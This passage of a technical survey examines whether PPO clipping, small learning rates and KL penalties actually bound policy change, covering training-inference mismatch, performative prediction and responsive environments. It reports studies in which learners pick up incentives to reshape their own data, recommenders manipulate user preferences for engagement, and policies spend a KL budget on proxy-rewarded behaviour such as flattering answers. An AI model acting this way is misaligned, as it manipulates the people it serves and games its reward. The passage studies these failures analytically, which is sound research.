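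The number of passes through each batch strongly affects whether PPO stays within its ratio limit. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Wang, Zhang and Gao found that PPO with ten passes persistently broke the limit, while PPO with one pass stayed inside it but learned less. They attribute the weaker learning to poorer estimates of how much reward each situation leads to, since fewer passes also mean less training for the network that makes those estimates.

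Clipping still has a substantial effect. When Wang, He and colleagues removed it or widened ε to 0.6, the ratios and divergences became much larger and the method failed on all the tasks. At ε = 0.6, the divergence in a single state sometimes reached 40 nats.

Engstrom and colleagues attribute more of the limit on policy movement to the rest of the code. They compared standard PPO with a version that had the same clipping rule but lacked additions such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. Average divergence rose over training in the stripped-down version, but peaked halfway and then fell in the standard one. The two sets of results are compatible. Clipping reduces how far the policy moves, but a developer cannot predict that distance from ε alone.

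Descriptions of PPO often don't distinguish the intended limits on the policy from their actual effect. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) says that clipping constrains the probability ratio to the clipping range. It argues that RLHF confines the updated policy to the overlap between two regions, one around the current policy and one around the reference, and that the overlap shrinks as those policies move apart. This describes the intended effect fairly, but neither region has a strict boundary in practice.

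### Common and rare tokens

A ratio cap lets the probability of a common token change much more than that of a rare one. At a cap of 1.2, a token with probability 0.5 may rise to 0.6, an increase of 0.1. A token with probability 0.0001 may rise only to 0.00012, an increase of 0.00002, which is 5,000 times smaller. The KL divergence is about 0.02 nats for the common token and about 0.000002 nats for the rare one.

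A cap on the probability ratio helps in cases like the robot in the corridor, whose chance of leaving rose from 0.001 to 0.01. The KL divergence per step was small, but the ratio was 10. If clipping had enforced a cap of 1.2, one update could have raised the probability to at most 0.0012. The cap therefore limits how quickly rare actions become more likely, including those that lead to new situations, more than an average KL limit does.

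Clipping can miss a large shift in probability when a token was already likely. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio r is 0.81, inside the usual clipping range, although 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens. The paper also shows why the ratio is an unreliable measure of how far the policy has moved. The total variation distance between the old and new policies equals half the average of |r − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy. PPO in effect estimates that average from one draw, which is a poor estimate when the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.

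Their alternative, DPPO, tests the change in the sampled token's probability instead of the ratio. This change is never larger than the total variation distance, so it can understate how far the policy has moved. In the three-token example, it is still zero. A second version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens, which would catch the shift in that example. It performed about as well as the first version in training. Like PPO, both versions switch off a sample's gradient without pulling the policy back.

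Two related proposals address other weaknesses. *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a projection that maps the policy's token probabilities back into the trust region. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises DPPO for applying the same threshold at every position. An early token affects all the text after it, so a change in its probability can shift the data more than the same change near the end of an answer.

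Exact enforcement would not produce a useful performance guarantee either, at least for long answers. Qi and colleagues derive two guarantees for language models. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a total variation distance of only 0.001, the better guarantee still allows a loss of about twice the largest possible reward, which is the whole range of rewards if they can be positive or negative.

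### Small learning rates

The learning rate limits how far an update moves the parameters, but the same movement can have very different effects on behaviour. For example, a policy with one parameter θ might choose heads with log-odds θx, where x is a number describing the situation. If θ rises from 0 to 0.01, the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.5025 when x is 1, and to 0.73 when x is 100. Unlike a learning rate alone, TRPO's matrix H accounts for this difference.

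A change in behaviour may have a much larger effect on what happens next. Wang, Zhang and Gao study robotics tasks in which small differences in movement grow exponentially. They estimate that the change in total reward scales with the parameter change raised to the power −ln γ / λ, where γ is the discount factor and λ is the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.1, the power is about 0.1, so making the parameter step 1,000 times smaller only halves the estimated effect on reward.

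Language-model training commonly uses learning rates around one in a million. Qi and colleagues tested whether such small learning rates make other step limits unnecessary. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve them all. Two methods without a trust region collapsed during training, whereas DPPO, which has one, reached nearly perfect scores.

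One study traced most of the instability to updates in which an answer scored badly and training cut a sampled token's probability by more than 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. Blocking them stabilised training, but blocking only cuts above 0.8 did not. Events this rare would barely change an average over the batch.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer on average, which it finds to be an early sign of instability. In its experiments, training was steadier with this schedule than with a constant rate.

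### KL penalties estimated from samples

A KL penalty needs an estimate of the divergence, because no one can list every possible answer. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compare three common estimators, which each assign a number to every sampled output. The table shows their values for the coin whose probability of heads rose from 0.5 to 0.7, where the true divergence is 0.082 nats. As before, π is the new policy and π₀ the reference.

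| Estimator | Value for heads | Value for tails | Average | Average gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(π/π₀) | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.082 | zero |
| ln(π/π₀) + π₀/π − 1 | 0.051 | 0.156 | 0.082 | that of KL(π₀, π) |
| ½ [ln(π/π₀)]² | 0.057 | 0.130 | 0.079 | that of KL(π, π₀), as intended |

The first estimator is right on average but varies a lot, and a single sample can give a negative value. The second is also right on average and varies less. The third is slightly wrong on average.

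Training needs the gradient of the divergence, however, and the estimators rank differently on that. Many programs put the estimate into the loss and differentiate it automatically. This treats the samples as fixed, so the gradient includes changes in each output's log-ratio but omits changes in how often the policy produces that output. For the first estimator, the part it includes averages to zero because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, so the penalty adds only noise. When Tang and Munos used this estimator to pull a policy towards a target in a small test with 100 possible outputs, the divergence grew.

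Differentiating the second estimator does pull the policy towards the reference, but it gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies in reverse order. This makes little difference near the reference. For the coin at 0.7, the intended gradient with respect to the probability of heads is 0.85 and the reversed one is 0.95. For a token that has risen from 0.0001 to 0.5, the intended gradient is 9.2 and the reversed one is only 2.0. The reversed penalty is therefore much weaker when the policy adopts behaviour that was very rare under the reference. The third estimator gives the correct gradient, though it is biased as an estimate.

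A further error arises for sequences. A common implementation adds up a separate loss for each token. This corrects the token probabilities in the passages the policy has reached, but omits the contribution of visitation shift, which is the effect of each token on which passages the policy reaches next. To include it, the gradient has to weight each token by the log-ratios of the tokens after it as well as its own.

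Tang and Munos found these problems in open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode of well-known methods. Putting the log-ratio into each token's reward, as in the form of RLHF that He and colleagues describe, can avoid both errors. The reward then includes a penalty for divergence, and the update for each token can take into account the penalties on later tokens.

In practice, the errors matter most at large divergences, where a penalty is most needed. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a KL penalty, the second estimator and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each level of divergence, and the first estimator did worst. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, which required the policy to move much further. The second estimator barely reduced the divergence, while gradients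 that accounted for the whole sequence reduced it fastest.

Even a correct gradient doesn't account for prompts missing from the batch. If a type of prompt makes up one in 10,000, about 95% of batches of 512 prompts contain none of it. Training on other prompts may still change the policy's answers to the rare ones, because the parameters are shared. A divergence of 5 nats on those rare prompts would add only 0.0005 nats to the overall average. Fresh samples solve this problem only if there are enough of them or the developer deliberately includes rare cases.

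### When the data come from another policy

Clipping and many penalties assume that the samples came from the policy against which the algorithm measures the change. In *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, Liu (2026) analyses what happens if they did not, for instance because they came from a mixture of models or from human writers. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy becomes

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp{[A(a) − λ·π₀(a)/π_data(a)] / β},

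where π_data is the distribution of the data and λ is a number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the data come from π₀, the λ term is the same for every action and only rescales the result. Otherwise it changes some actions more than others. Liu shows that λ is normally positive, so the formula favours actions that are common in the data.

Suppose two actions have equal probability under the reference, advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, and a penalty coefficient β of 1. The intended optimum gives the better action a probability of 0.73. If that action makes up 80% of the data, its probability at the optimum rises to 0.77, and the divergence from the reference rises from 0.11 to 0.15 nats, even though β is unchanged. A learner that reuses its own earlier output could therefore drift towards whatever it used to produce often. Liu's correction removes this bias by adding a second learned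 quantity to make the probabilities sum to one.

Language-model training has such a mismatch because developers usually generate text with one program and compute updates with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs give the same token different probabilities even with identical parameters, since they round numbers and order their calculations differently. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks are used.

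The true ratio between the updated policy and the one that wrote the text is the product of an update ratio and a mismatch ratio. Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.001, while the training program gave it 0.0015 before the update and 0.0018 after. The update ratio is 1.2, which clipping allows, but the mismatch ratio is 1.5, so the true ratio is 1.8. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also concludes that ordinary PPO clipping cannot deal with this source of error.

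Qi and colleagues found that training can succeed or fail depending on which probabilities the policy's step is measured from. Many open-source programs recalculate the old probabilities with the training program and measure the step from those. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to a stable DPPO run, the mismatch between the training and generating programs' probabilities grew and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they measured from the probabilities the generating program had used.

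Researchers disagree about whether the numerical part of the mismatch grows. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates it from policy lag, which arises when the generating program is still using older parameters. It finds that lag grows with the update while the numerical part stays roughly constant. *Beyond Precision* describes the mismatch as developing with the model and with noise in the gradients, in which case checking it only at the start of training would not be enough.

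Reweighting the samples only partly solves the problem. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that reweighting can correct the gradient, but the policy that performs best in the training program may still not be the best one in the generating program. The paper recommends removing the mismatch with a more precise number format. The remaining gap also affects later data because, as *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) emphasises, the generating program's version of the policy produces the next batch and eventually serves users. Token-by-token corrections also adjust only the probability of the next token given the preceding text, not how often the policy produces that preceding text.

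## What happens when users or the environment respond to the policy?

The bounds on visitation shift assume a fixed environment, so they do not cover response shift. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove one bound for a change in the policy and another for a change in the environment's rules. Added together, they give

‖d′ − d‖₁ ≤ [γ / (1 − γ)] × (A + E).

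A is the largest L1 change in action probabilities in any situation. E is the largest L1 change in the probabilities of what happens next, for any situation and action. Trust regions and KL penalties restrict A but not E. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so an E of 0.02 allows a shift of 1.98, almost the maximum of 2, even if A is tiny.

A limit on the policy can bound the shift caused by users' or the environment's responses only if small changes in the policy cause small changes in the environment. Research on performative prediction makes this an explicit assumption and derives its consequences.

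### Models that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper assumes that the data distribution, D(θ), depends only on the model's parameters θ. The designer retrains repeatedly, each time choosing the model that best fits the data the previous one produced.

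Their main assumption is sensitivity. The response is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant ε is the most the data can change per unit of change in the model.

The loss, the error that training minimises, is also assumed to have a gradient that changes by at most L per unit change in the parameters or the data, and curvature of at least m everywhere (strong convexity). If two models are a distance x apart, their data differ by at most εx, so the gradients of their average losses differ by at most Lεx. Because the curvature is at least m, the models that best fit the two sets of data are at most Lεx/m apart. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εL/m.

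If εL/m is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single performatively stable model, which is the best model for the data it produces. If εL/m is 0.5, ten rounds of retraining remove at least 99.9% of the initial distance to that model.

### What happens beyond the condition

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions is dropped. For instance, they construct a case without strong convexity in which the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, also states that retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of the assumptions fails.

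Retraining may not converge if the response is too strong. For example, suppose a model predicts an average outcome with a single number θ, and the outcome is then 1 + kθ. With squared error, L equals m, so the condition becomes −1 < k < 1. If k = 0.5, retraining from zero gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, and approaches 2. If k = −2, it gives 1, −1, 3, −5, with swings that keep widening. If k = 2, it gives 1, 3, 7, 15, and keeps growing without bound.

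Of the two failing cases, small steps fix only the one in which the environment counteracts the model's predictions. When the environment amplifies them, small steps only delay the growth. Suppose each update moves the prediction just 10% of the way towards the latest outcome. With k = −2, the swings disappear and the prediction settles at 1/3. With k = 2, the prediction still grows without limit, only more slowly, and passes 100 within 50 updates. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for single gradient steps sets a stricter limit on sensitivity than the one for full retraining. When L equals m, the limit is below 0.5 however small the step.

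A KL penalty toward a fixed reference can stop the runaway. If the prediction θ is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and the reference is the same distribution centred on zero, the KL divergence is θ²/2. With k = 2, adding a penalty of 3 per nat to half the squared error makes the next prediction (1 + 2θ)/4, and repeated retraining converges to 0.5. A penalty below 1 per nat would be too weak to prevent the runaway. The penalty needed depends on how strongly the environment responds, which the designer usually doesn't know.

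Researchers have also weakened the assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the response in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is closer to how KL limits work, because they also compare networks by their outputs, which can match even when the parameters differ. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from several earlier models as well as the latest one. The stored frames in the Atari experiments served a similar purpose, though the environment's rules did not change in those experiments.

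### Threshold responses

The sensitivity assumption rules out sudden jumps in how outcomes respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which every outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 if it predicts 0.5 or more. No finite ε describes this response, and no stable model exists. Fully retraining the model each round makes its predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

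Small updates make the problem harder to see but don't remove it. If each update moves the prediction 1% of the way towards the latest outcome, the prediction eventually alternates between about 0.4975 and 0.5025. If these are treated as probabilities of an action, the KL divergence between them is 0.00005 nats, well within any step limit in common use. The outcomes still switch between all zeros and all ones at every update.

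Whether thresholds cause such jumps depends on whether people share them. Suppose each user abandons a service when some measure of its behaviour passes a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. A move of 0.005 within that range drives away only 2.5% of users, so the total number of users changes smoothly even though each person leaves abruptly. If a regulator or an app store applies one limit to the whole service, the jump remains.

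*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that holds for any response, including threshold responses. They prove that a random mixture of the models a no-regret algorithm deploys is approximately stable. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the threshold example, a mixture of predictions just above and just below 0.5 produces equal numbers of zeros and ones, and 0.5 is the best prediction for that mixture. Only the average over rounds is stable, so the data can still change completely from one round to the next.

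### Reinforcement learning in a responsive environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to policies that act over many steps, where both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states can depend on the policy. One of its examples is self-driving cars, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, here without the factor 1 − γ, and assume that

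‖r_d − r_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_r‖d − d′‖₂ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_p‖d − d′‖₂,

where r_d is the table of rewards and P_d the table of transition probabilities that the environment adopts in response. In each round, the learner finds the best occupancy measure for the environment as it now stands, deploys the matching policy and waits for the environment to respond.

Under this assumption a stable policy always exists, but retraining may not reach it. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract (λ/2)‖d‖² from the total reward. This penalty is smallest when the policy spreads its visits evenly over situations and actions. With S situations, they prove convergence if

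λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

The required penalty is very large even in a small problem. With ten situations, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must exceed about 2 million, while the total reward cannot exceed 10 if the reward at each step is at most 1. The rewards would have almost no effect on which policy is best under such a penalty. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies the required λ by 10,000.

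Even a learner that takes small steps needs users or the environment to respond only mildly to its policy. Mandal and colleagues also analyse a learner that takes one gradient step of size 1/λ per round. For ten situations and γ = 0.9, their theorem requires ε_p to be below about 0.00000014, as well as a large λ.

### The grid-world results

The experiments needed far less regularisation than the theorem required. In a grid world, the learner chose the direction in which a shared character moved, and other agents could override the choice by majority vote for a small penalty. After each of the learner's updates, the other agents changed their voting policy by a fixed formula, with a parameter that set how abruptly they responded. The discount factor was 0.9.

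With λ = 1, retraining converged when the others responded smoothly, but not when the abruptness parameter was 200, which made their response close to a threshold. When the parameter was 10, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster with larger λ. The gradient learner converged with small steps and diverged with large ones. When the learner learned only from sampled runs, it reached a neighbourhood of the stable policy that shrank as the number of runs grew.

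These results support the theory's prediction that regularisation and smooth responses both help. They provide little evidence about how much regularisation a real service would need, because the other agents' formula was smooth by design and had no memory of earlier rounds, and a grid world has far fewer situations than a conversation.

### What carries over to KL penalties

Unlike the usual KL penalty, Mandal and colleagues' penalty applies to the occupancy measure instead of action probabilities and has no reference policy. It draws the learner towards even coverage of the environment, whereas a KL penalty draws it towards the behaviour of an earlier model.

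Their argument relies on the penalty's curvature, which keeps a small change in the environment from moving the best policy far. They say that their results extend easily to any strongly convex penalty, although one step of the published proof relies on the penalty being quadratic. Chen and Huang use a penalty based on the entropy of the policy's actions and prove that it is strongly convex in the occupancy measure. A KL penalty to a fixed reference differs from this one only by a term that is linear in the occupancy measure, so it has the same curvature. A KL penalty summed over a run should therefore stabilise retraining in the same way, at least in small problems where the policy visits every situation and the reference gives every action some probability. Working out how strong the penalty must be would require a new proof.

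Step limits work differently because a penalty measured from the current policy is zero at that policy, and so is its gradient. If the current policy isn't the best one for the present environment, some small move still raises reward by more than it raises the penalty, provided no action has a probability of zero. The penalty therefore slows learning but leaves the set of stable policies unchanged. In the one-number model, small steps likewise only delayed the runaway, while the reference penalty created a new stable point.

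### Why a stable policy can be a poor one

Stability means only that retraining would not change the policy. Chen and Huang show that a stable policy may have little value, using a simulation with five situations, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it, so the learner earns more reward by being predictable. The transition probabilities also depend on the policy.

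Both methods that Chen and Huang compared started from the uniform policy, which takes each action with probability 0.25. Every action then gives a reward of 0.25 in every state, so a learner that treats the environment as fixed finds no advantage in any of them. Retraining stayed at the uniform policy for all 401 iterations. A policy that always took the same action would have received a reward of 1 per step. It also scores higher on their full objective, which includes a bonus for randomness, with 1 per step against 0.94 for the uniform policy. If the starting policy had been the reference, the KL divergence from it would have been zero throughout and the data would not have shifted, but the learner would have missed three-quarters of the available reward.

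Chen and Huang's own algorithm looks for a performatively optimal policy, which earns the most reward in the environment it brings about. The algorithm tries small random changes to the policy, measures each one after the environment has responded, and moves the policy in the direction that did best. In the simulation, it escaped the uniform policy. Chen and Huang prove that it approaches the optimum if regularisation is strong relative to the environment's response. Their settings imply about 800,000 policy evaluations, and outside a simulator each one would mean exposing people to a slightly different policy and waiting for them to adapt.

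In performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues bound the gap between the stable and optimal models by an amount proportional to ε, so the two are close when the response is weak. But the optimal model can lower its error partly by changing the outcomes it predicts. In one of their examples, the forecast affects a coin's probability of landing heads. Suppose that probability is 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is 0.722, which matches the resulting probability. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 0.75, although heads then comes up only 72.5% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Someone who wants forecasts to match the actual probabilities would prefer the stable model.

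### Environments with memory

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. But people remember what they have seen, so the same policy may produce different data in its fiftieth week than in its first.

Suppose a news feed's reference policy shows a sports story half the time, and the new policy shows one 52% of the time. Each sports story raises a user's taste for sport by 0.125, and any other story lowers it by the same amount. Under the reference policy, taste stays level on average. Under the new policy, it rises by an average of 0.005 per round, or 5 after 1,000 rounds. If taste also moves 1% of the way back to its starting point each round, the average rise levels off at 0.5, where the two effects cancel.

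The policy's divergence from the reference is 0.0008 nats in every round, whether or not taste recovers. A limit on divergence per round therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, even though the eventual shift is ten times larger in one than in the other. The total divergence over a user's history reaches 0.8 nats after 1,000 rounds, which would at least show that something is building up. But that total is also the same in both cases, because it measures only what the policy did.

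In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) add memory to the theory by letting each round's environment depend on both the current policy and the previous environment. They assume that the dependence on the past is below 1, so if the policy stays the same, any difference between two environments shrinks and the environment settles into a limit that depends only on the policy. In the news feed, the dependence is 0.99 when taste recovers and exactly 1 when it doesn't, so the theory covers only the case with recovery.

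Their convergence guarantee weakens as memory grows longer. It requires regularisation proportional to 1/(1 − ε), where ε is now the dependence on the past, and a number of retraining rounds inversely proportional to ln[2/(1 + ε)]. If ε rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the required regularisation increases 50-fold and the number of rounds about 57-fold.

Waiting between updates can help. Rank and colleagues analyse a method that keeps each policy in place for several rounds before retraining, so that the environment has time to adjust. When the environment responds only weakly to the current policy, this method needs less regularisation. They also propose a version that learns from the data of all those rounds instead of only the last, and it converged faster than the alternatives in their simulations. The frequency of updates therefore matters as well as their size. If the environment responds slowly,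 frequent updates can each look harmless because most of an update's effect arrives after the next one.

### Do slow updates remove the incentive to shape data?

The theory of retraining assumes that the learner takes its present data as given. But a learner may gain from changing its future data, and Krueger and colleagues tested when learners act on this incentive. They distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether the learning algorithm reveals it. A recommender that considers only the next click cannot learn that driving away unpredictable users would benefit it later, so the incentive stays hidden.

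Their first test is a prediction task with two random targets, both averaging zero. Ignoring any effect on later data, the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other target has no variance at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Shaping the data in this way adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces error later. A learner fails the test if it makes the high prediction.

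The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages zero, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only its current reward, which means defecting. They count cooperation as a failure because it means the agent has learned to give up current reward to improve its own future situation.

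Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The loss and the rewards did not change, but learners in large populations often failed. More frequent copying also led to more failures.

Part of the reason is that copying rewards results over more than one step. That doesn't explain why some populations failed even when copying took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it is probably collecting the benefit of its earlier move.

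A learner can pick up this correlation without any copying. Krueger and colleagues trained 30 agents with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, again with a discount factor of zero. Ten learned to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly receives the reward for cooperating twice (0) or defecting twice (−0.5), so its estimates don't favour defection, even though defecting always gives a higher immediate reward. Without an artificial starting memory and starting state, the agents always defected. The result still shows that a short planning horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

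Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner improves its environment, the next learner gets the benefit. In both tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, and it stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation. It worked less well in small populations with frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

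### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small network that learned to predict which article a user would click. Users became more loyal if the top story interested them, and seeing a story raised their interest in similar ones. The researchers compared 20 independent learners with a population of 20 in which copies of the more accurate learners periodically replaced the less accurate ones. They repeated the comparison 20 times.

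With copying, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for this task because the copies of the site become different over time, so a good recommendation on one may be a bad one on another.

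Ordinary learners also shifted their users in this simulation, because its rules make some shift unavoidable. Below 60% accuracy, the population with copying caused less shift than ordinary training at the same accuracy. The extra shift appeared only among more accurate learners, and only when loyalty changed faster than interests and the site started with a roughly even mix of users.

### Selection as a pressure that step limits miss

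These experiments suggest that a step limit can miss an important influence on the deployed policy. In the recommender simulation, both groups used the same learning rate, and the only difference was that one also copied whole networks. Copying can replace a learner's policy with a very different one all at once, and no learning rate or clipping range limits that change. Developers do something similar on a smaller scale when they train several runs, or save many checkpoints, and deploy the one with the best results.

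A single round of selection has a limited effect. If one run in 1,000 happens to shape its users, choosing the best of 20 runs deploys such a policy at most 2% of the time. Repeated selection is more powerful. When copies of the best 20% of learners replace the worst 20%, one learner's descendants can double in each round, so a single outlier could have 128 copies after seven rounds. This can happen even if every learner keeps each of its own updates small.

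Selection favours shaping only if the score includes its benefits. Comparing checkpoints on live engagement gives an advantage to a policy that has made its users easier to predict, but comparing them on a fixed set of old examples does not. A reference limit still holds after selection, because if every candidate is within a certain divergence of a fixed reference, so is the winner. The gap in coverage therefore concerns step limits, though selection may still favour candidates that use their allowed divergence to influence people.

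Krueger and colleagues did not add trust regions or KL penalties to their learners, so their results do not measure how much such limits would have helped. Slow updates alone would not have hidden the incentive to shape the data. The learners that passed did so mainly because their objective covered only the present step. If a learner's objective includes future rewards, shaping the data can increase that objective at any learning rate, and a lower rate only makes the learner take longer to learn to do so.

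### Limiting the shift in preferences itself

A designer can try to limit the change in users directly, instead of limiting the policy and hoping that users change little. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a trust region for preferences. The designer specifies some preference changes that seem safe and penalises the recommender when its users' preferences depart from them.

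Carroll and colleagues use two standards of safety. Under the first, preferences stay as they were at the start. Under the second, preferences change as they would have if the recommender had chosen its content at random, which the researchers treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. For each standard, they ask how engaging the items that users chose would have been to someone with the safe preferences. A recommender that has changed its users a great deal scores badly, because it serves content that they would not have enjoyed before.

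A user's preferences are not directly observable, so a network trained on past interactions infers the current ones and predicts how they would change under a new recommender. This requires an assumption about how people choose among items given their preferences. The network also has to predict reactions to recommenders it has never seen.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who behaved more predictably when they held certain preferences, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. They used PPO to train one kind of recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. The table gives the total scores over a ten-step interaction for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

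| Recommender | Engagement | Engagement judged by initial preferences | Engagement judged by preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by moving users' preferences towards one small region, and PPO's clipping did not prevent this. A short planning horizon reduced the shift without eliminating it, as in Krueger and colleagues' news site. The recommender that considered only immediate engagement still moved preferences in the same direction, though less far.

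The penalty kept preferences much closer to both standards. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30% for the long-term recommender. The improvement in the last two columns is partly expected, because the penalised recommenders trained on those scores. A more informative result comes from training the penalised recommender only on the learned model of users and then testing it on the simulated users themselves. It still scored 5.61 and 4.43 on the two standards, against −1.24 and −1.83 without a penalty. The learned model overestimated the scores of unpenalised recommenders, but it ranked the penalised one higher, as the true scores did.

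The method requires someone to choose which changes count as safe, and no measurement can settle that choice. People change their tastes for good reasons, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender that kept those tastes fixed would also be undesirable. Random content is not neutral either, because in the simulation it moved preferences in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommenders. The scores are averages over users, so a large change in a few people could go unnoticed.

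A KL penalty avoids these difficulties but cannot detect changes in users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues' penalty can, but its accuracy is limited by that of its user model, which they have tested only on simulated people whose true preferences they knew.

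## What can a policy exploit inside a divergence budget?

A reference limit restricts how much a policy changes, but the proxy reward determines which changes it makes. If the proxy gives high scores to a behaviour the designers don't want, the policy can use its whole divergence budget on that behaviour.

### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Under the penalised objective, E[r] − β·KL(π, π₀), the best policy is the reweighted version of the reference introduced earlier:

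π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's outputs. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this for r in the objective gives, for any policy π,

E[r] − β·KL(π, π₀) = β ln Z − β·KL(π, π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the single best policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for a hard cap, with β replaced by a multiplier that depends on the cap.

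For any two outputs a and b, the formula implies

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β].

Two answers with the same proxy score keep their relative frequency, even if one is much more useful than the other. An answer with a higher score becomes more common relative to one with a lower score, whatever the reason for the difference.

In the earlier coin example, a reward for heads moved the probability of heads to 0.7. The same reward for tails would move the probability of tails to 0.7 and produce the same divergence. If heads stood for honest answers and tails for flattering ones, someone who monitored only the divergence could not tell which had become more common.

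### How much change a budget allows

Suppose a behaviour has probability p under the reference and q under the new policy. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The divergence equals this minimum if the new policy preserves the relative frequencies of outputs within each group, those that show the behaviour and those that don't. The table lists the highest probability of the behaviour that each budget allows, calculated from the formula.

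| Probability under the reference | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 3 nats | 10 nats | Cost of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 77% | 100% | 4.6 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 16% | 40% | 100% | 9.2 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26% | 76% | 13.8 nats |

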